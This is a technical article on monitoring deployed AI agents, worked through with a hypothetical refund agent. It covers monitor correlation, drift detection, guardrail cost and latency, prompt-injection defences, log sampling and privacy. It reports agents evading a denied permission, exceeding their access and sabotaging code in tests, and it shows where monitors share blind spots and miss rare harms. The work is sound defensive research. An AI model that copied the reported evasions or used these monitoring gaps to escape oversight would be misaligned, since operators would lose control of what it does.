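Two monitors are most useful together when they make different mistakes. For a monitor's alert, the ratio r/f is how many times likelier the alert is in a harmful run than in a harmless one. If two monitors make their errors independently, the odds of harm after both have flagged a run are

odds after = odds before × (r₁/f₁) × (r₂/f₂)

For the refund agent, the odds before any alert are 10 to 19,990. An alert from the first monitor multiplies them by 90 (0.90/0.01), and an alert from the second check multiplies them by 19 (0.95/0.05). The resulting odds are 0.855 to 1, which is the 46% probability in the table.

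The multiplication works only if knowing one monitor's result says nothing about the other's, both among the harmful runs and among the harmless ones. If the errors are correlated, the probability that both monitors flag a harmless run is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their false alerts. Suppose each monitor flags 1% of harmless runs and the retailer reviews only runs that both flag. With independent errors (ρ = 0), there would be 2 false alerts a day. With a correlation of 0.3 there would be 61, and with a correlation of 1 there would be 200, as many as with one monitor.

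The retailer could instead review every run that either monitor flags, to miss fewer harmful ones. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful runs and the misses are independent, 1% of them get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. But false alerts nearly double, to about 400 a day, if they are independent.

#### Shared blind spots

Monitors that depend on the same information tend to make correlated errors. For example, the misfiled note about a lost parcel could lead monitors at both the model and orchestration layers to accept the refund. The courier's delivery record comes from a separate source and would contradict the note.

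Monitors can also share a blind spot because they use the same model or learned from the same examples. Two copies of one model that read the same trace are likely to misunderstand the same sentence. Using records from different layers reduces the overlap in what the monitors read, but they can still share a blind spot if one model interprets all the records.

The retailer can look for shared blind spots by listing confirmed harmful runs and noting which monitors missed each one. If two monitors each missed 10 of 100 runs and their misses were independent, they would share about one miss. Eight shared misses would mean the second monitor adds little. However, the list leaves out harmful runs that nobody has discovered.

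#### Evidence from security alerts

Some security teams use risk-based alerting, which combines weak alerts about the same computer or user into one score. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each is too common to investigate on its own, but all three on one computer within a day may indicate malware.

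They tested five reasons for ranking an alert higher:

- The rule that raised it has a high severity level.
- Many other alerts concern the same computer or user at about the same time.
- Those alerts come from different rules.
- Alerts of this type are rare.
- Alerts of this type do not recur at regular intervals.

Across eight sets of alerts, a weighted combination of signals had an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for the best single signal and 0.72 for severity alone. One well-chosen signal therefore provided most of the improvement over severity, while combining signals added a smaller gain and made the results more consistent across sets. These AUROC values don't show how many of the top-ranked alerts would be real in a given company.

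The third reason applies to the refund agent. A broken order database could produce hundreds of alerts about missing look-ups, but it wouldn't normally cause changes of payout account too. A run with both deserves attention before a run with five alerts of the same type. Uetz and colleagues rank the alerts instead of setting a cut-off, so analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

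Roelofs et al. (2024) report a stronger result. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model that combined weak alerts found all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. The result comes from one company, and the 592 can include only attacks that someone had identified.

A combination can also do worse than one of its parts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were generated, one detector would have a precision of 57% and the combination only 13%, because the combination wrongly flagged 9.4 times as many real images. The retailer should therefore compare any combination with its best single monitor, at the rate of harm it expects in use.

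### Detecting a slow rise

Single-run monitors are poor at detecting that a fault has become slightly more common. A weekly count is better, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The retailer's amber threshold of 22 missing look-ups for kitchen appliances has a 2.9% chance of a false alarm in any one week and a 78% chance of at least one over a year.

#### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses over time:

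Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's count, k is an allowance slightly above the normal count, and S starts at 0. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. In a normal week the count is usually below k, so S falls back toward 0. S can't go below 0, so a month of low counts can't offset high counts later.

Suppose the retailer wants to detect a rise from 14 missing look-ups a week to 21. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the best allowance is

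k = (21 − 14) / ln(21/14) ≈ 17.3

With h = 12, four weeks of 21 give S values of 3.7, 7.4, 11.1 and 14.8, so the alarm comes in the fourth week, even though 21 is below the amber threshold. If the rate stays normal, false alarms will be at least about 130 weeks apart on average. A higher h makes them rarer but delays the real alarm. The retailer also has to adjust k when the number of refund calls changes.

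CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but if it runs long enough it will eventually raise one.

#### Tests that remain valid at every look

An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks at the results. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this idea to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). Their test ignores changes in the data that do not make the model substantially worse. It needs correct answers for at least some of the model's decisions, so an employee has to check some of the refund agent's decisions.

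Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of checks needed by adding a second model's judgements. Their method estimates the error rate as

estimate = η × M + E − η × C

M is the error rate the second model reports on runs no employee has read. E is the rate an employee finds in a small random sample, and C is the rate the second model reports on the same sample. The difference between E and C corrects the second model's bias. The method uses earlier data to set the weight η, which determines how much the estimate relies on the second model.

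Suppose the second model judges 3% of 1,500 refunds to be wrong. An employee reads another 100 and finds 5 wrong, but the second model finds 2 of them wrong. With η = 1, the estimated share of wrong refunds is 3% + 5% − 2% = 6%. The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is a poor judge, but a better judge makes it less variable.

The monitor then compares two bounds and raises an alarm when

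Lₜ > U₀ + ε

Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, U₀ is an upper bound on the error rate in a reference period, and ε is the increase the company will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues construct Lₜ so that it holds at all times at once with a chosen probability, so checking it repeatedly doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

#### How much sooner the alarm comes

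In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions. At each step, they had the correct label for one answer but not for the other 15. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test that used only the labelled answers. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

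With the second model, the alarm came earlier but still after a long delay. By default, the tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a company that would stop its agent whenever an alarm was raised. A stricter limit would make the delay longer.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose the refund agent has had an error rate of 2% for 1,000 steps, the tolerated limit is 3%, and the rate suddenly rises to 6%. The average will pass 3% only after another 333 steps, even if the monitor has the exact error rate at every step. CUSUM would respond sooner because it doesn't let earlier good performance offset later errors.

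The method is also unsuitable for very rare harms. By step 500 an employee would have checked 500 runs, which would contain an average of 0.25 harmful ones at the refund agent's rate of 10 in 20,000. The retailer could use the method for common errors, such as replies that misstate the returns policy, as long as it chooses the checked runs at random and doesn't rely on complaints and reversed refunds to select them.

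### Estimating the source of risk

An alarm about a rising error rate does not identify the cause. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that estimates how much of the risk comes from each part of an AI system as well as how large it is. They define risk as expected harm, the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by its damage, and divide it into three parts:

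R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

CENTRY does not observe these parts directly. It treats them as hidden quantities that change slowly, and separates them from the rapid changes in the system's ordinary behaviour. It works in a cycle:

1. It predicts how the AI system and its environment will interact.
2. It measures how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction.
3. It estimates which combination of the three risks could explain the difference.
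4. It updates its model and its rules for responding, such as using a different dataset or model.

CENTRY gives a probability distribution for each source instead of naming a single cause. Suppose the refund agent starts to make more mistakes in the week that its provider changes the model and the retailer imports new product data. CENTRY could estimate how likely the model and the data are each to be at fault, and revise those estimates as more runs arrive.

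Behaviour alone may not show which layer is at fault. Anthropic's users made similar complaints in 2025 and 2026, although the faults were in different layers. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the three effects may not be uniquely identifiable from behaviour, and they describe the sum as a working division rather than a claim about causes. Their system can learn from records of past faults whose causes are known, but the retailer would have to collect those records first.

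The three sources also leave out much of what goes wrong with agents. For example, orchestration software can pay a refund twice by retrying it, but the design has no term for that software. Banerjee and Raju say that users can add terms for tools, human oversight and interactions between agents, but every added term makes it harder to tell the sources apart. They support the design with theorems that hold under stated assumptions and an illustrative example.

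### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI has published figures from one of the largest known uses of an agent monitor. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's account from March. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole conversation, including messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level, and people review the suspicious cases.

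The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. That figure does not apply to OpenAI's other agents, such as the one that opened the Medicare files during an evaluation.

In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and each conversation counts as one run, at most about one run in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would have produced at least 200,000 false alerts. People can practically review 1,000 alerts, but IT Brief UK does not report the number of low-severity alerts or how many of the 1,000 were correct.

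The alerts led to at least one change. An agent had tried to get around a denied permission, and OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

#### A vendor's much higher figure

Codenotary, which sells a monitoring product called AgentMon, claims a far higher rate. According to Techzine, AgentMon monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 35,000 hours a day.

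The two figures are not comparable. Codenotary counts interactions and includes operational anomalies such as unusual retries and excessive token use, while OpenAI counts conversations of at least moderate severity. Codenotary's 7% is also the share of interactions that were flagged, not confirmed as problems, and the company sells monitoring, so it benefits if the number sounds alarming. The figure could reflect many unsafe agents, a low threshold for flagging, or both.

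#### Why the number of missed cases remains unknown

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. If some kinds of misbehaviour look normal to both the employees and the monitor, neither will report them, and the number of such cases cannot be estimated from the published figures.

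The number of employee reports matters as well. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had found all of them, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. The comparison gives no upper limit on the share the monitor misses among cases that employees don't notice.

A company could read a random sample of runs that the monitor did not flag, but this takes a lot of time when harm is rare. If the retailer spent 500 hours reading 3,000 unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, the rate of harm among all unflagged runs could still be as high as 0.1%, or 20 runs a day. That is twice the total number of harmful runs in the example.

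Planting known cases takes less work, but it measures detection only for the kinds of cases someone thought to plant. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs more tests of this sort before it can confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. In one test, where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI notes that the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

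## Checking before or after an action: delay, computing cost and storage

OpenAI's monitor assesses a coding session within 30 minutes after it ends. By then the agent's actions have taken effect, so people can use an alert to repair any damage but not to prevent it. A monitor can prevent an action only if the agent waits for the check to finish before acting.

### Before, during and after

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, groups checks by when they happen. A check before an action decides whether a proposed tool call may proceed. A check during a run tracks data and changes so that software can stop the run partway. A check afterwards examines the finished trace and its effects to find the cause of a fault and help repair it.

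Checking before an action is more valuable when nobody can undo the action. If the refund agent pays €48 to the wrong person, an employee can usually reverse the payment, but nobody can take back an emailed reply that contains another customer's home address.

| Timing | Wrong refund of €48 | Reply with another customer's address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Prevents the payment | Prevents the email | The agent waits, and a false alarm holds up a good action |
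| During the run | Prevents the payment only if an earlier step raises an alert | Prevents the email only if an earlier step raises an alert | Computing throughout the run, and half-finished runs for staff to complete |
| After the run | Lets an employee reverse the payment | Lets the retailer inform the people affected and fix the fault | Storage and review |

An invented calculation shows when a check in advance is worth its price. Suppose it costs one cent and catches 90% of errors. One refund in 2,000 is wrong, and the retailer fails to recover €18 of it on average. The check then saves 0.9 × €18 / 2,000, or 0.8 cents per refund, which is slightly less than it costs. One reply in 20,000 reveals an address, and each such reply does €2,000 of damage. Here the check saves 9 cents per reply. (This leaves out false alarms, which make early checks less attractive because each one delays a customer.)

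Stopping a run partway works only if the software reacts quickly. Anthropic's first output classifier scored the model's text at every token and could halt it mid-answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an implementation error in a public test let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful content. An agent could write six 20-token refund calls in that many tokens.

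*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) proposes a single check just before the agent's final reply, because checks on every tool call add up to a noticeable delay. The monitor reads the reply together with the tool calls and results that led to it. For the refund agent, this would stop the email with the wrong address but not the €48 payment, which the agent makes before it writes to the customer.

### How long the agent waits

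The delay depends mostly on how much a language model has to do. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time several systems added to harmless tasks for agents in simulated physical environments. Fixed rules added almost no time. Systems that called a specially trained model once per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. Systems that had a model interpret rules, or had several models debate, added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

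Results for software agents are similar. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, which compares each tool call with written permission rules. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a model to examine every tool call. Each check takes 0.6 seconds, and the checks take 2.53 seconds per task in total, or about 7% of task time.

A slower check can save time for the person who handles the alert. The monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. Llama Guard, a small classifier, takes 0.15 seconds on the same hardware but returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The slower monitor also gives a reason and, if it refers the decision to a person, a question for that person.

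The refund run from the earlier trace lasts 9.4 seconds and includes three tool calls. Adding a 0.6-second check to each call would lengthen the run by 19%, while checking only the payment would lengthen it by 6%. A customer in a live chat might notice either delay, but one waiting for an email wouldn't.

A monitor can also do some of its computation in advance. ProbGuard, which estimates the risk of a run from its sequence of steps, took 430 milliseconds on average to calculate a probability. Its model of the agent stays fixed during use, so Wang and colleagues calculated the probability for every state beforehand and stored the results. Each decision then took 5 to 8 milliseconds with few states, 28 with 16 states and less than 50 with 32. In the driving tests the delay was about 100 milliseconds, which the researchers consider acceptable if the monitor runs less often than the car's controls.

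Calling a slow monitor only for doubtful actions also saves time. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), rules and a small statistical model decide most cases within milliseconds, and a language model judges the remaining 3.1%, taking 1.2 seconds for each. For a run with two actions, the average delay is about 0.07 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds if the language model judged both. Most runs have almost no delay but a few are delayed by more than a second, so the average is a poor guide to any one customer's experience.

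*DreamGuard* (2026) tries to reduce the computation each check needs by keeping a compact summary of the run instead of having a language model reread its history. It stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the system interrupts safe runs.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

A check uses computing power even when nobody notices the delay. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* calculated this figure by applying estimated costs per token to a random sample of real queries, assuming that the classifiers ran efficiently.

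Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by having a cheap classifier read everything and an expensive one read only what the cheap one flagged. Kramár and colleagues trace this design, called a cascade, to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick test rejected most of the picture. The cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and s the share of traffic that the cheap check passes on. In Anthropic's first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and s was about 10%. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the cheap check accounts for 77% of it. The best way to save more was therefore to make the cheap check cheaper.

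A probe does this by reusing activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. With c₁ close to zero and s at 5.5%, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's computation, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

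| System | Cost of the classifiers, previous generation = 100% | Traffic read by the expensive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | All |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | All |
| Small classifier first | 27.8% | About 10% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | About 5.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1%. The cascade accounts for only part of the fall from 23.7%. A newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier, together with more efficient software, cut that classifier's compute use to a third before any lighter check was added. The two percentages also have different bases, since the older one is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer one to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The more direct comparison in the table still shows a 29-fold reduction.

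As with the retailer's second check, the strong classifier never checks what the less compute-intensive one lets through, a drawback that *Exstill* (2026) also notes. OpenAI has accepted using more computing power for GPT-6 Astra. According to *Exstill*, it monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misalignment and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

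The retailer can't put a probe on a model it reaches through an interface, but it can build a cascade in which rules select the runs that a model then checks. If a model check costs one cent per run, checking all 20,000 runs costs €200 a day. Checking only the 5% that contain an unusual step costs €10, but the model would not check any harmful run without such a step.

### When HARDE calls its monitor

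A company has to decide which actions deserve a model's attention and what happens after an alert. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, present a method for tuning these decisions automatically. The software around the agent has three adjustable parts:

1. The trigger looks at each proposed action and lets it pass, blocks it or calls the monitor.
2. The monitor, a language model, judges the action in the context of the run.
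3. The feedback part tells the agent why the software blocked an action and how to continue.

For the refund agent, a trigger could let order look-ups pass, block any export of the customer list and send refunds to the monitor.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, improves the parts. It first tries out a change to each part separately and writes a guide to what helped. It then revises one part per round, for up to ten rounds, and the method keeps the version with the highest "safe success":

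SS = (1/N) Σ (1 − aᵢ) uᵢ

Here N is the number of test cases, aᵢ is 1 if the attack in case i succeeds, and uᵢ is 1 if the agent completes its proper task. A case counts only if the agent completes that task and the attack fails.

The table shows results from two sets of tests. AgentDyn places malicious instructions in tool results, while SHADE-Arena gives the agent a harmful second task during long assignments. The monitor was Qwen3-8B, a small model, in every row except the last, which used the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

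| Test and method | Tasks completed | Attacks prevented | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, no monitor | 92.5% | 86.9% | 81.6% |
| AgentDyn, monitor at every step | 13.6% | 100% | 13.6% |
| AgentDyn, HARDE | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% |
| SHADE-Arena, no monitor | 41.9% | 38.7% | 16.1% |
| SHADE-Arena, monitor at every step | 29.4% | 94.1% | 23.5% |
| SHADE-Arena, HARDE | 50.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
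| SHADE-Arena, HARDE with the stronger monitor | 50.0% | 98.4% | 50.0% |

On AgentDyn, the small monitor stopped every attack but also blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent finished few tasks. HARDE also stopped every attack, without that drop in completed tasks. On SHADE-Arena with the small monitor, HARDE had a higher safe success score but let 43% of attacks succeed, compared with 6% for the monitor that checked every step. A retailer worried about theft of its customer list might reasonably prefer checking every step, despite the lower score.

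Feedback to the agent mattered more than the trigger that decides when to call the monitor. With the stronger monitor on SHADE-Arena, safe success fell from 50.0% to 35.7% without the trigger and to 15.4% without the feedback. ProbGuard's results also suggest that feedback helps, since its agent finished far more tasks with a warning than with a forced stop at the same threshold. In one AgentDyn case, a file contained an instruction to invite a stranger to a code repository. The monitor blocked the invitation, and the agent followed the feedback to return to uploading the user's files.

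SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, and Liu and colleagues used three of them for tuning. That leaves 14, so one case can change a result by about seven percentage points. Every case in the table contains an attack, whereas nearly all of the refund agent's runs are harmless. When Liu and colleagues removed the attacks from AgentDyn, the agent completed 94% of its tasks with HARDE and 90% without it, so the extra checks did not seem to hinder it.

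### Storing traces

Checks after a run depend on which records the company has kept. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storage and processing costs would be impractical for a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They give no figure, and the costs vary greatly between agents.

Suppose a refund run produces 200 kilobytes of text and storage costs €0.02 per gigabyte per month. The retailer would add 4 gigabytes a day and, after a year, pay about €30 a month. With the same number of runs, an agent that operates a web browser and saves 100 one-megabyte screenshots per run would add 2,000 gigabytes a day and cost about €14,600 a month after a year. For the refund agent, having a model or an employee read the traces would cost far more than storing them.

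Storage needs also depend on the format of the saved records. In the earlier example of a 40-call run, only 20,000 of the 410,000 input tokens are new text, because the software resends the history at every call. Saving only the new text at each call avoids storing the same text about 20 times.

### Sampling

A company can reduce all these costs by keeping only some runs. If it keeps each run independently with probability q, the probability that it keeps none of the k runs affected by a problem is

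(1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1% and k = 10, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

| Affected runs | Chance of keeping none, q = 1% | Chance of keeping none, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically zero |

Sampling works well for tracking trends because common problems appear even in a small sample. A 1% sample of the refund agent's runs contains about 200 a day. If 5% of replies normally misstate the returns policy, about 10 of the 200 will do so. If the rate doubles, the number rises to about 20, and a count that high would occur by chance on fewer than 0.4% of normal days. The accuracy depends on the number of runs in the sample, so a retailer with ten times as many runs could keep 0.1% of them and learn as much about this error.

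Sampling works poorly for rare and severe events because the retailer needs the trace of the particular run, and an accurate estimate of the rate doesn't help. At 10 harmful runs a day, a 1% sample would contain one about every ten days. If the agent sends out the customer list once, there is a 99% chance that investigators won't have the trace. The application records would still show that the data had left, but perhaps not why.

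Sampling also makes patterns that extend over several runs harder to detect. If one customer receives fifty refunds, a 1% sample has only a 9% chance of containing two or more of them. The retailer should therefore update its count of refunds per customer, which takes almost no space, before it discards any traces.

#### Keeping all high-risk runs

The retailer can keep every run that meets certain conditions, such as a refund above €200, a change of payout account or a denied permission, and sample the rest. The software has to hold each trace until the run ends, because it can't know at the start what the agent will do. If a harmful run meets one of the conditions with probability r, the chance of keeping none of k such runs becomes

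[(1 − r)(1 − q)]ᵏ

With r = 50% and q = 1%, the chance of losing a single harmful run falls from 99% to about 50%, and the chance of losing all ten falls from 90% to 0.1%. But if none of the conditions covers a kind of harm, r is zero for that harm and the chances stay at 99% and 90%. Evidence can also arrive too late. In the earlier example, only a fifth of reversed refunds were reversed within a week of payment, so if the retailer discarded traces after seven days, the trace would often be gone before the reversal.

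Error rates estimated from such a collection need correcting because high-risk runs are overrepresented in it. Suppose the retailer keeps all 600 high-risk runs from the day's 20,000, and 194 of the other 19,400. It finds 60 errors among the high-risk runs and 2 among the others. The raw error rate is 62 in 794, or 7.8%. But each of the 194 other runs represents 100, so the estimated rate for the whole day is (60 + 200) / 20,000, or 1.3%.

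### Tiering monitoring by risk

In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen argued that companies should extend this idea to whole deployments and monitor those with the highest stakes most closely. They say that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance would get more detailed logs and more frequent checks than one that summarises meeting notes. A company can start on this alone, whereas a shared format for traces requires the whole industry to agree.

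The same principle works within one agent. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, recommends matching controls to the type of action in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He would let an agent read data freely within an approved scope, check reversible changes more strictly, and require human approval for irreversible ones. He says requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, because people had to approve even routine diagnostic steps.

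Tiering has a strong case where attention is scarce, but someone has to assign the tiers before anything goes wrong. An agent's purpose can be a misleading guide to its tier. A 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could have exposed private files, although the agent's job is to summarise emails and documents. Meta's agent only answered a question on an internal forum. A company would do better to base the tier on what the agent can read, whom it can reach and who acts on its answers. It should also keep a small random sample from the lowest tier to check whether the tier is right.

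### Limits on permissions

A limit on permissions uses fewer resources than monitoring because a rule takes milliseconds to check and needs no reviewer. It is also more reliable for the actions it covers. If the refund agent has no permission to export the customer list, no planted instruction can make it use that permission. Assaraf makes the related point that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it.

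In the best published result for such limits, no attack succeeded against Open Agent Passport "under restrictive policies", according to *Sovereign Agentic Loops*. This result means little without the share of legitimate work that the policies allowed, because a policy that blocked every tool call would achieve the same result and leave the agent useless.

Limits don't stop an agent from misusing permissions it needs. The refund agent must be able to pay €48, and a rule that allows this payment will allow it whether or not the customer is owed the money. Marín and Chaudhary describe such rules as checking whether a specific action is allowed right now, while their own system checks whether risk is growing. *AgentTrust* (2026) likewise calls sandboxes, which confine an agent's actions to a closed environment, "necessary but orthogonal" to judging the actions.

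| Problem | Permission limit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Export of the customer list | Prevents it if the agent doesn't need the permission | May detect it too late |
| €48 refund to a customer who is owed nothing | Allows it | Can detect it by comparing the email, order and ledger |
| Gradual rise in wrong refunds | Allows it while each refund is within the limit | Can detect it from counts over time |
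| Limit set wrongly by an employee | Fails without warning | Can detect actions that should have been impossible |

Removing a permission prevents any misuse that requires it, including misuse nobody predicted, so Srikumar and Nguyen's argument that limits work only against predicted failures is too broad. Their argument is more convincing for the permissions that remain. The retailer should therefore begin by removing permissions the agent doesn't need, such as the right to change payout accounts, and spend its monitoring budget on payments and replies.

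The limits on an agent also need checking. Assaraf describes a security test in which a configuration error gave an agent internet access, and the agent entered three real systems before it stopped. He counts a limit as working only if a forbidden action has no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record. The retailer could test this by disabling payments, having the agent request a €250 refund, and checking that the request was refused and the refusal fully recorded.

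## Who holds the records and who may read them

The retailer can test its €200 limit alone because its own software blocks payments above it. Many of the other records of a refund run belong to different companies. For example, the retailer might buy access to its model from a provider, use a fraud agent run by a supplier, and send refunds through a payment company.

| Holder | Records it has | What it can't see |
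|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text of every model call, token probabilities, activations, classifier scores | Rejected payments, reversed refunds, complaints |
| Retailer (deployer) | Trace, emails, orders, customer notes, its own payments | Activations, changes to the provider's servers, the fraud agent's steps |
| Supplier of the fraud agent | The fraud agent's model calls and tool calls | The customer's full email, whether the refund was correct |
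| Payment company | Payments, bank rejections, destination accounts across many shops | Why the agent requested the refund |

The provider receives more of the run than the table might suggest, because tool results become part of the next model call. The order price, the fraud agent's reply and the transaction number therefore pass through the provider's servers. But the provider doesn't learn whether a bank later rejects the payment or an employee reverses it.

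### Indicators that one company can't build alone

The provider can't calculate the share of refunds reversed within seven days because it has no record of the reversals, and the retailer never receives the activations it would need to train a probe.

Rao and colleagues found the same division in their workshops and literature review. Model developers often don't know how customers use a model unless deployers monitor that use and pass the information on. Deployers know little about the model's components and training data. They cite an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without access failed. A single team's failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the general complaint about missing information.

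Some patterns are visible only to a company that serves many deployers. Suppose someone emails 200 shops the same planted instruction to issue a refund. Each shop's classifier flags six emails that day instead of the usual five, which looks like chance. A provider that serves all 200 shops could find 200 copies of the same text. If the shops also share a payment company, that company could see that the refunds went to one bank account, but neither company would have the other's evidence.

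The companies could help each other without exchanging customers' emails. The retailer could send the provider the identifiers of runs that ended in a reversed refund, and the provider could say whether its classifier scores for those runs were unusual. The provider would have to store the scores with the retailer's identifiers for at least six weeks, since reversals can take that long.

Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Sharing full logs without consent can be illegal if they contain personal data, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share them. The review found no central body to which companies could report serious flaws, and attendees were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability.

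#### Joining logs from different companies

Even companies that agree to share may find their logs hard to combine. In the refund run from the earlier trace, the fraud agent replies 5.7 seconds after the start and the payment begins at 7.0 seconds. If the supplier's clock is two seconds fast, its log puts the reply at 7.7 seconds. A monitor that merged the logs by time would wrongly show the payment starting before the fraud agent replied. The retailer can avoid this error by using the time its own software received the reply.

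Finding out which company's component caused a mistake is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical group of agents that approve payments. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so when a payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can easily tell which part caused it or who is responsible. The same problem could arise between the refund agent and an outside fraud agent.

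### A shared format for traces

Srikumar and Nguyen propose an industry-wide format for agent traces. Each trace would include which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They also want the format to include privacy rules from the start on what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them.

In a shared trace format, the field for a customer's payout account could have a label that limits access to the payments team and requires deletion after 60 days. Every monitoring tool that followed the format would apply the same limits, even after the trace moved to another company. OpenTelemetry's conventions already give many of the fields common names, so the main step left would be to agree on what to record and who may see it.

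A common format would make shared records easier to read, but it would not require the fraud agent's supplier to share any. Srikumar and Nguyen's three kinds of information also leave out what happened after the run, such as a reversed refund.

### Why the traces are themselves a risk

The trace of a refund may contain the customer's name, address, purchases and refund history, and anything else she mentioned, such as an illness that delayed the return. At 20,000 runs a day, the retailer would collect 7.3 million traces in a year. Someone who broke into the trace store could copy them all without accessing the agent.

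Traces can also contain secrets that give access to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems hold user data, company documents and API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access a service. Having all of these in one place makes the systems attractive to attackers. If the refund agent's software writes the payment system's key into a trace, every employee who can read traces can also get the key.

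Records can harm the people they describe even when everyone who reads them is authorised. The University of California, Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* acknowledges that comprehensive logging can amount to continuous surveillance, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Logging can surveil staff as well as customers. For example, a retailer that measures how many wrong refunds an employee catches is collecting data on that employee's performance, and managers may be tempted to use it for more than improving the monitor.

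### What each privacy remedy destroys

A company can reduce these risks by removing personal details, storing metadata (such as times and tool names) without the text, deleting traces early, or letting analysts see only summaries of many runs, but each of these measures also removes some signals.

| Remedy | Signals it keeps | Signals it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Redact names, addresses and account numbers | Order of steps, amounts, most planted instructions | Changed payout accounts, replies about the wrong customer |
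| Store metadata without content | Loops, retries, missing look-ups, denied permissions | Wrong amounts, planted instructions, misleading replies |
| Delete traces after 30 days | Anything that staff investigate within 30 days | Causes of refunds reversed later, origins of old customer notes |
| Show analysts only groups of runs | Common topics and trends | Single harmful runs and rare errors |

#### Redaction

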